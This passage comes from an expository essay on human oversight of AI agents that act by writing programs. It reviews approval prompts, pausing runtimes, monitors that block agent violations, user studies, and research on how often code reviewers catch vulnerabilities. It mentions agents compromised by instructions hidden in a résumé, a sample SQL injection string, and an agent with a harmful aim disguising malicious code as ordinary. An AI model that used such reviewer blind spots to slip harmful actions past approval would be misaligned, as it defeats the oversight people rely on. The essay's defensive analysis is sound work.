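Moving from calls to programs also changes what the software around an agent can check. Dunkel describes this tradeoff in unusual detail, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks, since he designed a system that uses programs. His format, DADL, describes a company's web services to agents. Each service has one file that lists its endpoints, the addresses where it accepts particular kinds of request. A shared runtime reads the files and carries out the requests. In April 2026, the public collection had 1,833 tools from 20 services. Describing them all to a model the usual way would take about 142,000 tokens. DADL reduces this to about 1,000 by giving the model only two tools. One searches the collection, and the other, `execute`, runs a program that uses whatever the search found.

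The saving comes at the expense of anyone who supervises from outside. Under ordinary tool calling, a company can put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools and have it stop any `send_file` request whose "to" field isn't on an approved list. The checkpoint compares one field with one list. Once the agent sends programs, the field may contain an expression such as `contact["email"]`, and the checkpoint has to analyse the code or wait until the program runs. (Static analysis, the automatic examination of a program's text, can do part of this.)

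With DADL, the chat application also can't set permissions for individual tools. A user of an ordinary agent might let it read tables freely but require it to ask before sending a file. With DADL, the application receives a request to run `execute` in both cases, so it can't apply a different setting to each. Dunkel notes that the runtime could offer each tool separately again, but the model would then need all the tool descriptions that the design was meant to avoid.

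Inside the runtime, each tool still has its own label, usually "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous", and the runtime uses it to check permissions on every call. This stops an agent that may only read records from deleting them, even if the deletion is buried in a long program. Instructions hidden in a document can't get round the check either, although Dunkel warns that they could now produce a whole sequence of calls instead of a single one. But the invoice program would pass every check, because the agent may read invoices, write files and send things to the auditor, and no label records that these rows must stay in the company.

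DADL does offer reviewers one firm guarantee, which Dunkel calls Declarative Closure. The tools in any definition file can reach only a finite set of endpoints, and a person can identify that set by reading the file alone. A hand-written tool server generally can't guarantee this, since its code may construct a new address while it runs. Even with DADL, reviewers can't tell in advance how often a program will use those endpoints, in what order or with what values, because that depends on the data.

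This gives a reviewer an outer limit on what a program can do. If no file lists an endpoint that sends data outside the company, then no program the agent writes can send any through these tools. The reviewer can check this once, before the agent has written anything. If sending is on the list, as it must be for the invoice errand, the reviewer learns only that the program could send the rows to the auditor. Reading the list also takes work, since the file for the software site GitHub runs to about 2,700 lines. And the limit holds only if the sandbox keeps programs from reaching the network some other way, for which Dunkel claims no security proof.

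Most of the readable part of DADL contains no code. Dunkel expects security and compliance staff who can't program to review the definition files. A few files contain short programs for jobs that need several endpoints. He has these flagged and advises reviewers to treat them "as code, not configuration".

### Pausing a running program

A reviewer can approve a program without approving everything in it, because the harness can let the program run and stop it at each call that matters. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows developers how to mark a tool as requiring approval, and its *How Code Mode works* explains what happens when a program calls such a tool.

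In the invoice program, the developer would mark `send_file` as needing approval. Lines 1 to 9 run normally. At line 10 the runtime records the tool and its arguments as a pending action and shuts the program down. The application then shows the action to the user. If she approves it, the runtime restarts the program from line 1, but each call that finished the first time returns its recorded result instead of running again. When the program reaches line 10, it sends the file and continues. The user can take hours to answer because the runtime has stored everything it needs to resume.

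Pausing the program for approval restores the user's view of actual values, such as an address taken from the contact list. The company can again set separate rules for reading and sending. A prompt can also appear for calls that are missing from the program's text because a library or subagent makes them, as long as they go through the same runtime.

But the pending action in the invoice case consists of `send_file`, "report.csv" and "auditor". The prompt for call 5 showed the user the same information, and they will probably approve it again. Showing the pending call together with the program would help, because the user could then see line 9 when deciding. Cloudflare's runtime stores the source code, so an application could do this, but the example in Cloudflare's documentation shows the user only a list of pending actions.

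Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions*, the documentation for another code-writing agent, describes a fuller version. The user approves the program as a whole, and then the harness stops for approval at every tool call and shell command inside it, with variables already replaced by their values. It splits a chain of shell commands into separate requests, so that approving a harmless command doesn't also approve a destructive one later in the chain. (A longer shell script still gets a single approval.) The invoice errand would need five approvals, one for the program and four for its calls, unless the user had set rules to allow the reads and the write. A program that sent 40 files in a loop would need at least 41, even though the loop had let the reviewer check one rule instead of 40 requests. Michael and Roesner point out that people tend to grant too much when prompts overwhelm them,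 and Cloudflare accordingly advises asking only about actions with real consequences, such as payments, emails and changes to data.

A pause can also leave a program half finished. If the user refuses, the program ends, but the calls it has already made stand. Suppose the invoice program had emailed a payment reminder to each supplier on the unmatched list before it reached line 10. Refusing line 10 would keep the rows in the company, but the reminders would already have gone out. Cloudflare provides a separate rollback that works backwards through the completed calls and undoes those for which a developer has written an undo step, but no undo step can unsend an email.

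When a paused program restarts, it has to repeat the same calls in the same order with the same arguments, or the runtime stops it with an error. A program that uses the current time or a random number can easily fail this test unless it stores the value. Calls that run in parallel may arrive in a different order the second time, so Cloudflare tells developers to make calls one at a time in any program that might pause, which gives up some of the speed that led people to adopt programs. The recorded results also go out of date. If a program reads the invoices on Monday and the user approves it on Thursday, the auditor gets Monday's figures.

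On Anthropic's platform, the program waits in place instead of restarting, so a developer can show the user an approval prompt during the wait. But each call has a four-minute limit, so the prompt works only if the user is available to answer within that time.

Some harnesses don't pause for approval when a program calls a tool. LangChain's documentation warns that these calls bypass its approval prompts, so a tool that needs permission when the model calls it directly will run without permission when a program calls it. An option that gives programs direct access to files also bypasses the prompts. A developer who switched an existing agent to programs and missed this warning could lose approvals that had worked until then.

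The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep consequential tools out of programs. Pydantic lets developers exclude a tool by name, so the model has to call it directly. OpenAI similarly advises using direct calls for actions that need approval. In the invoice errand, a program would save report.csv and a separate tool call would send it, so the user would again have to judge the action by a file name and a recipient.

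## How well people judge agents from single calls and logs

With most agents, people already have to judge an action by its name and arguments. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems and finds that most have users approve one command or call at a time. A few, such as the coding agent Devin, have users approve a whole plan. Requiring code would help oversight only if reviewers could judge actions better from programs than from these approval prompts and the logs that sometimes come with them.

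### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers gain from seeing more than the pending call. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each of them approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, for 960 decisions in total. Six of the 12 requests broke a rule the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest took 12 steps. A different group of 20 volunteers used each of four approval screens.

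The plain prompt had only a short description of the action. Another screen added the exact arguments. The log screen also had the user's original instruction and a complete chronological record of events. The last screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, had the same facts as the log screen, organized for the reviewer. It quoted the user's instruction, listed the exact action awaiting approval, and stated above the buttons the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind this statement to check it. The ledger never labeled an action a violation, because that would have given its users a fact that the log's users lacked.

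| | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Instruction and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
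| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

People who saw only the plain prompt approved more than half of the rule-breaking requests, while the ledger's users approved fewer than a quarter. The ledger's users were a little more cautious in general, but that explains only a small part of the difference, since they refused 37 more of the 120 rule-breaking requests and only seven more of the 120 legitimate ones. Using the ledger also took more effort, and decisions took about twice as long.

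The ledger's advantage over the log is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between a 19.7-point reduction and a 3.8-point increase (the 95% credible interval). The ledger probably helped, but the data are compatible with no effect. Ledger users also decided about five seconds faster, though the credible interval for that difference only just excludes zero. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

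The ledger didn't help with every kind of violation. Reviewers approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. In 12-step workflows, they approved 13 of 60 with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, such as data passing through one file after another, they approved 7 of 30 with either. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. A program might also make the chain easier to follow, but the study didn't show reviewers any programs.

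Unsafe approvals fell by 11 points between the screen with exact arguments and the screen with the log, which is the improvement most relevant to code. But the log screen added both the history and the user's instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A program shows how the agent's steps fit together, but it doesn't contain the instruction. If most of the improvement came from reminding people what the user had asked for, a developer could get it by showing the instruction beside an ordinary tool call.

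The ledger's statements were also always correct in the study. In real use they would come from an automatic monitor, and reviewers would not see any violations it missed. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Of the 80 cumulative violations in that test, it caught 69, but only 51 when its record of events was incomplete. Hossain and colleagues say a further study should show people wrong statements and measure whether they notice.

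The same monitor can block the actions it flags, along with any it can't classify. In a test with agents built on two small open models, blocking reduced the violations carried out in 120 runs from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. No screen improved the human reviewers' decisions by as much, although the reviewers were tested on different cases.

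### When the prompt leaves nothing out

Reviewers sometimes have all the information they need and approve the action anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, so participants could spot a problem just by comparing the prompt with the task.

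The 34 people who reviewed each action individually let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%. They also allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The overreach rate is high partly because 30 of them approved one mild case, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without it, the rate is 32%. Twelve people let the agent read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have noticed that nobody had asked for these actions but thought them helpful, or not cared much because nothing real was at stake.

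Readable code can do little to prevent approvals of this kind, because the prompt already contained what the reviewer needed. A program that posts the user's travel plans would be no clearer than a sentence describing that action, and most of these participants would probably have found the program harder to read.

Yan also asked 35 of the participants to set rules before the day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, they could allow the actions, forbid them or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about overreaching actions, they approved 133 of 199, a higher rate than among participants who decided on every action individually. The reason can't be determined from the study. A program gives people something more concrete to judge in advance than a category such as "spending money", but seeing it early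 only helps if they are willing to refuse it.

All these participants at least knew that their job was to allow or refuse actions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied 303 people who had other work to do, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email with an agent's help. The researchers had compromised the agents, for instance by hiding instructions in a résumé. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. With only a one-time notice about risks at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and just 2.7% could describe what was wrong. When a dialog box interrupted them at a suspicious output, 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% described it correctly. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

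The alerts worked best where checking was easy. On a web search task, they raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50%. On a travel booking task, where people had to compare itineraries in detail, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. If the same is true of code, its value for oversight will depend on whether people can check a program more quickly than the equivalent calls.

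Technical expertise didn't help. With the one-time notice, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other participants. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but a three-point gap is weak evidence that expertise makes people less likely to notice. In one scenario, the agent recommended a malicious Python package to people working on a software project. All of the professionals missed it, as did more than 90% of the others.

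### What people miss in a trace

Software practitioners say they look at more than approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they check its reasoning, logs or record of steps. People don't necessarily read these records from start to finish. Users of a trace display for coding agents, interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), mostly used it to answer a particular question. This is efficient, but it only helps them find problems they already suspect.

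*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what people miss when overseeing agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and can also run code. Its trace contains the planned steps, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

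In the opening study, participants had an agent do three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The tasks were to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of twelve. The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many focused on the final result unless something in it looked wrong.

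Traces can also be wrong when they rely on the agent's description of its own work. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the calls the agent actually made and their effects. Reading a program before it runs has a similar limitation, because the shop may not accept an item that the code tries to add to the cart.

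### Better displays and false confidence

The researchers then tried three shorter displays of a finished task and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

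Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Code could mislead reviewers in the same way. The flowchart was the closest of the three to a program, because it showed the steps in order and boxed any that the agent repeated, much like a loop. A program contains more detail, so it might expose errors that the flowchart hid. But it also presents an orderly process, and a reviewer who approves of the general approach may not look closely at the line with the error.

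For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full trace in a new display. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text, screenshots or code. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the ordinary trace. They were right on 37 of 48 answers (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace.

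The averages in the paper imply that the new display didn't help participants find more errors, since they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people using the ordinary trace had mistakenly rejected. The new display seemed to make people faster when they caught an error, at 230 seconds instead of 271, although with so few participants this could be chance. It also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

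Hossain and colleagues found the opposite. People who used their ledger had better-calibrated confidence than people who used the log. The source of the information may explain the difference. The ledger's statements were true and came from a record independent of the agent. The researchers who marked up the browser agent's traces followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that it wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. A false claim could easily be more misleading in a tidy display than in a messy one. But the tasks and participants also differed, and neither study tested this explanation.

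### Watching an agent use a screen

Some agents click and type in ordinary websites, and their users may watch them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of supervision on websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

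Tang and colleagues report that people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone in 14 of the 16 tasks. By their own figures, avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed the same in four and fell in two. The largest gain was on the box that was already ticked, which 33% avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising. Operator may account for much of the improvement. In earlier runs without a supervisor, it had avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervisors' avoidance rates were above 90% on those 11 tasks, and 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25% on the other five.

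Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about the others. Supervisors reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than people working alone, but they avoided it more often, partly because they tended to stop the task whenever the agent did something unexpected.

Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One saw it buy a product and assumed it had picked the cheapest. A program could have shown whether this was right if the selection had been done in code, for example by sorting the products by price and taking the first. If the model had instead chosen a product after reading the page and then written a line to buy it, the code would not have shown the reason for the choice.

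### The missing comparison

None of these studies showed participants a program in place of the calls. A few people in the browser studies looked at code, but only alongside the rest of the trace. Five searches of arXiv, where much of this research first appears, found no experiment that presented the same agent plans to reviewers as code and as calls, though one may exist elsewhere.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has the closest design. Participants see a model's reasoning in six formats, and the researchers rotate planted errors so that people judge each format both with and without them. But participants assess reasoning that leads to an answer rather than decide whether an agent may act. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares plans written as a sequence, a checklist, pseudocode (an informal outline in the style of a program) and a narrative.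 It measures how well agents carry out the plans, not whether people can judge them.

Without a direct test, the case for code rests on analogy. Reviewers did better when they had more of the relevant facts, and perhaps better still when someone had assembled those facts for them. A program would give reviewers some of the facts and partly assemble them. But the ledger's users read a sentence in plain English, whereas reviewers of a program would need to know how to read code, which Hossain and colleagues didn't require of their volunteers.

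A fair experiment would have to separate the format from the timing, since people might judge agents better from programs only because they see them before anything runs. Researchers could show one group a program and another group the same steps as a list of proposed calls, with the user's instruction beside both. They would also need to include some plans that the agent had split across several programs.

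## How often code reviewers find harmful code

Programmers have long reviewed one another's code, so there is much more evidence about people reviewing code than about people reviewing agents. In most software projects, a developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and at least one colleague reads it before it joins the project. Researchers have measured how often these readers catch vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The reviewers in these experiments judge code as a product rather than as an agent's action, but the case for readable code depends on how often trained people notice something dangerous in a program they have agreed to read, and the results indicate how often they do.

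### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

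Reviewers do much better when a flaw looks familiar. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. Participants didn't know that the study was about security. For 80 of them, the code was open to SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text straight into a database query. In simplified form:

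```
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employee_id + "'"
```

In a standard textbook attack, someone enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID, and the query matches every employee. The other 66 participants received code that didn't check whether a number entered by the user was positive, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one.

The SQL injection and the unchecked number both come from a failure to check what the user typed, and a programmer would fix them in much the same way. But 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Reviewers didn't need special security training to see that a negative number could cause trouble, but they had to think of the attack themselves. Many of those who caught the SQL injection said they recognised it at once.

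The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. Sixty people never found the flaw, 45 of whom had reviewed the code with the unchecked number. The warning probably helped, but no comparison group reread the code without one, so some of the gain may have come from the second reading.

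About half the participants found an ordinary bug in the code that was unrelated to security. Some of those who missed the unchecked number had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability, so carelessness doesn't explain all the misses.

Reviewers found vulnerabilities even less often in a later study of a different kind of software. In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) paid 35 developers to review programs for Solana, a platform where programs hold and transfer digital money. The three files were 60 to 140 lines long, each contained a serious vulnerability, and the instructions again didn't mention security. Twenty-eight of the 35 developers found no vulnerabilities, and nobody found all of them. Twenty-nine would have released at least one of the vulnerable files.

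Only two participants found the vulnerability in the shortest file, which had 60 lines, compared with four for each of the longer files. The program in that file called another program chosen by the user without checking which one it was, so an attacker could substitute a program that credited them with millions of tokens. This was also the type of flaw that the fewest participants felt able to explain. The numbers are too small to show that short files are harder to review, but they also give no reason to think that people will spot a flaw just because there is little code to read.

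These experiments gave somewhat different results on whether experience helps. Andreina and colleagues found almost no relation between how long people had been reviewing Solana programs and how many vulnerabilities they found. In the 2021 experiment, people who frequently reviewed code did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Regular practice and an interest in security may matter more than years in the job.

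### What an instruction changes

The best evidence on how to improve detection comes from *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), which randomly assigned 150 participants to one of four sets of instructions. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. They all reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which handled registration for a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities.

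One exposed passwords in an error log. When a database query failed, the program recorded the whole query in a log file so that a developer could investigate:

```
log.error("Query failed: " + query)
```

This simplified line is normally good practice, but here the query included the new user's email address and unencrypted password, so anyone who could read the log could read both.

The other vulnerability was in how the service protected stored passwords. A well-designed service stores a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is a value calculated from the password that is hard to turn back into it. This program calculated the hash with MD5, an old method designed for speed, so an attacker who steals the hashes can test guesses very quickly. The name "MD5" appeared plainly in the code, but a reviewer had to know that the method was no longer safe to spot the vulnerability.

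One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instructions as the second group plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions chosen to fit this code. Both checklists had questions that pointed to the planted flaws.

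| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who succeeded divided by the number who didn't. Without the instruction, 8 people found at least one flaw and 25 found neither, so the odds were 0.32. In the three groups with the instruction, 84 found at least one and 33 found neither, so the odds were about 2.5. The share of people who found at least one flaw tripled, from 24% to 72%. Only 37% of those with the instruction found both.

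The instruction seems to have worked by changing what people looked for. Reviewers who weren't given it often said they had been checking the code's structure or readability, and three said that finding the weak hashing wasn't their responsibility. The only one who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) also found, in interviews with 10 developers and a survey of 182 practitioners, that most did not immediately mention security when describing what they look for in a review. In Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, freelancers said they felt responsible for security but didn't focus on it, even when reviewing code that stored passwords. Almost half wanted to release the insecure code. A prompt about security made a significant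 difference in that study too.

Telling reviewers to look for security problems doesn't give them the knowledge to spot one. Most of the reviewers who were told to do this and still missed the weak hashing said they didn't know enough to recognise it. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

Adding a checklist to the instruction made no measurable difference. With groups of about 40 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, such as the short list's seven-point gain in finding the weak hashing. A large benefit would probably have shown up, since the short list matched the code as well as any checklist is likely to. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it helped. A few ignored it or read it only after finishing the review.

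This is mildly encouraging for someone designing an approval screen, because a sentence telling the reviewer what to look for is easy to add. But people who approve an agent's actions already know that they are there to stop bad ones. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment knew this and still approved 55% of rule-breaking requests when they saw only a plain prompt. A more specific instruction, such as "check where each piece of data ends up", might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

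The experiment also had no harmless version of the code, so it didn't measure how many harmless programs the instructed reviewers would have rejected. People told to look for security problems may assume there are some, and part of the gain could have come with more false alarms, as the 2013 results suggest.

### Which defects escape in real projects

Experiments with volunteers don't show whether reviewers do better on projects they know and care about. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, examined real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They searched the comments on about 400,000 reviews for security-related words and confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. Starting from 239 defects that reviewers had missed and developers had later fixed, they also identified 374 reviews that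 had approved the code responsible.

The researchers collected the successes and the failures separately, so 516 out of 890 isn't an estimate of how often Chromium OS reviewers catch a security defect. The data can still show how the two groups differ. The table gives eight of the 15 kinds of defect in the study.

| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
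| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at once | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory area | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Exposing a resource to someone who shouldn't have it | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

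Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of the program. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function by its name, but to see that access control is faulty, they have to know who should have access and what the rest of the program already checks. The search words may exaggerate the contrast a little, because they included "race", a term for one kind of coordination fault, and the names of several dangerous functions, which made comments about these defects easy to find.

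The kinds of defect that reviewers missed are also closer to what an agent's reviewer needs to catch. The invoice program, for example, exposes data to someone who shouldn't have it, and reviewers can't tell that from the line of code that sends the file.

Missing context evidently makes code review harder for AI models as well as people. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of pull requests have more trouble explaining what is wrong when the evidence is implicit or lies outside the change. In one set of tests, an agent correctly identified three of four vulnerabilities in the easier cases and none of three in the harder ones, although it had blocked all three at least once.

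Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when a change was spread over more folders, which was the strongest predictor in their statistical model. The number of folders was closely related to the number of files and lines changed, so it may partly reflect the size of the change. Reviewers had about 4.5 times the odds of catching a defect if the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made them more careful. They also did better when the review took longer and when they had often reviewed the same file before.

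Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or hurried, or that reviewing for security takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. These are all correlations in one project, and busy reviewers may, for example, receive harder changes.

### From pull requests to code actions

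A code action is in some ways easier to review than a pull request, partly because it is usually much shorter. The invoice program has ten lines, compared with 160 in the 2022 experiment, so a person can hold all of it in mind. The results from Chromium OS suggest that small, concentrated changes are easier to review. The Solana results are a reason not to expect too much from brevity, particularly since a short program often leaves the important details to the functions it calls or to programs that ran earlier. Reviewers of ordinary software also do badly in these cases.

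A code action also runs only once, on a task the reviewer can find out about. Someone reviewing a web service has to consider anything that any user, including an attacker, might type into it, which was the difficulty with the negative number. The reviewer of a code action only has to work out what the program will do now. If it is going to send a file, there is usually a line that sends it. A reviewer who set the task also knows what they wanted, and reviewers in a large project often lack that kind of context.

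But when a program runs only once, nobody gets a second chance to catch the harm. The 239 defects that escaped review in the Chromium OS study all came to light later, and developers fixed them, some perhaps before they did any damage. If a reviewer approves the invoice program, though, the auditor has the rows a moment later.

A code action reaches the reviewer untested, so the reviewer may spend time wondering whether it works at all. A pull request usually arrives with test results, and participants in the 2022 experiment were to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so they could concentrate on other things. Still, the lack of tests matters less than it might seem, because ordinary tests check that a program does what its author intended. They would not have revealed either planted vulnerability, and they wouldn't reveal an agent sending the wrong data on purpose.

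Time is a more serious disadvantage. The Solana developers took a median of about 52 minutes to review 320 lines, or roughly six lines a minute. At that pace, reviewing the ten-line invoice program would take more than a minute and a half. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no code to read and spent between 16 and 39 seconds on a typical decision, depending on the screen. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log, and people who were interrupted for longer were less likely to find it. Approval prompts often interrupt users who are doing something else.

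If the result from Chromium OS holds elsewhere, a lone reviewer may not be much worse than a group. Losing the chance to discuss the code could matter more. A developer who doesn't understand part of a pull request can ask its author, wait for an answer and request changes, but an approval prompt usually doesn't allow this. Even if the agent can answer questions, its answers are of limited use to a reviewer who suspects the agent itself.

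The participants in these experiments were developers, who can read code, but many people who use agents can't. All the code was also meant to resemble the work of human programmers, and reviewers may read a model's code differently.

### Correct code put to a wrong use

The reviewers in these experiments were looking for known types of flaw, such as SQL injection, which security organisations catalogue and courses teach. A developer who has learned about one of these flaws can recognise it in other programs. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) criticise research on code review for concentrating on known vulnerabilities and neglecting the coding weaknesses that can lead to them. Such research is even more limited as a guide to overseeing agents, because code that carries out a harmful plan may contain no such weakness.

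The line in the invoice program that saves the raw rows is correct Python. An attacker couldn't exploit it, and no catalogue of security flaws lists it. The same line would be right in a task where the user wanted the auditor to have every row. A reviewer can't tell from general knowledge of security whether the user wanted that here.

Of the planted flaws, the password in the log is probably the closest to a harmful plan in an agent's program. The logging line works as intended, and it is harmful only because of what the query contains and who can read the log. To catch it, a reviewer has to follow sensitive data to a place where it doesn't belong. Only 3% of people did so without an instruction, and 46% did with one. For programmers who read a short program properly and know to look for misuse, 46% might be a reasonable first guess at how often they would catch a harmful plan, but the true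 rate could be higher or lower. An agent's program may name the file and the recipient openly, which would make the harm easier to spot. On the other hand, everyone agrees that passwords don't belong in logs, whereas a reviewer has to remember or look up that this particular auditor should see only totals.

In the experiment's scenario, the planted flaws were a colleague's honest mistakes, so participants had no reason to suspect deception. An agent with a harmful aim might choose the most ordinary-looking version of a program, so reviewers could miss its harmful code more often than they miss accidental flaws.

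A review of voting software came closer to that situation. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces an account by the computer scientist David Wagner, who ran the review with Ka-Ping Yee. Yee had written Pvote, a Python program for voting machines, to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. For the review, they deliberately added a bug that election officials' usual tests would miss. They told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, and promised to answer truthfully only factual questions whose answers the reviewers could check independently.

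Wagner posted the altered code as a puzzle for readers, without revealing the bug or how many of the original reviewers found it. Those reviewers knew that a particular 100 lines of the program contained at least one bug, and they had a document explaining why the original program was supposed to be secure. A person approving an agent's program would usually have no such document, and no one to tell them that there was anything to find. Most programs in real use are harmless, which makes it harder to keep looking.

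## How people read code written by a machine

The reviewers in the experiments on vulnerabilities had no reason to think that a machine had written the code. Anyone who approves an agent's program knows that a model wrote it, which could make them more or less careful. A model's code may also read differently from a person's. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 people, most of them students, repair faulty programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Eleven of them praised the code's style and readability, and some preferred it to human code because it had clearer names and more comments. But it also contained mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as a zoo program that gave a lion feathers. Reviewers who treat untidy code as a warning sign may find few such signs in code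 written by a model.

### What eye tracking measures

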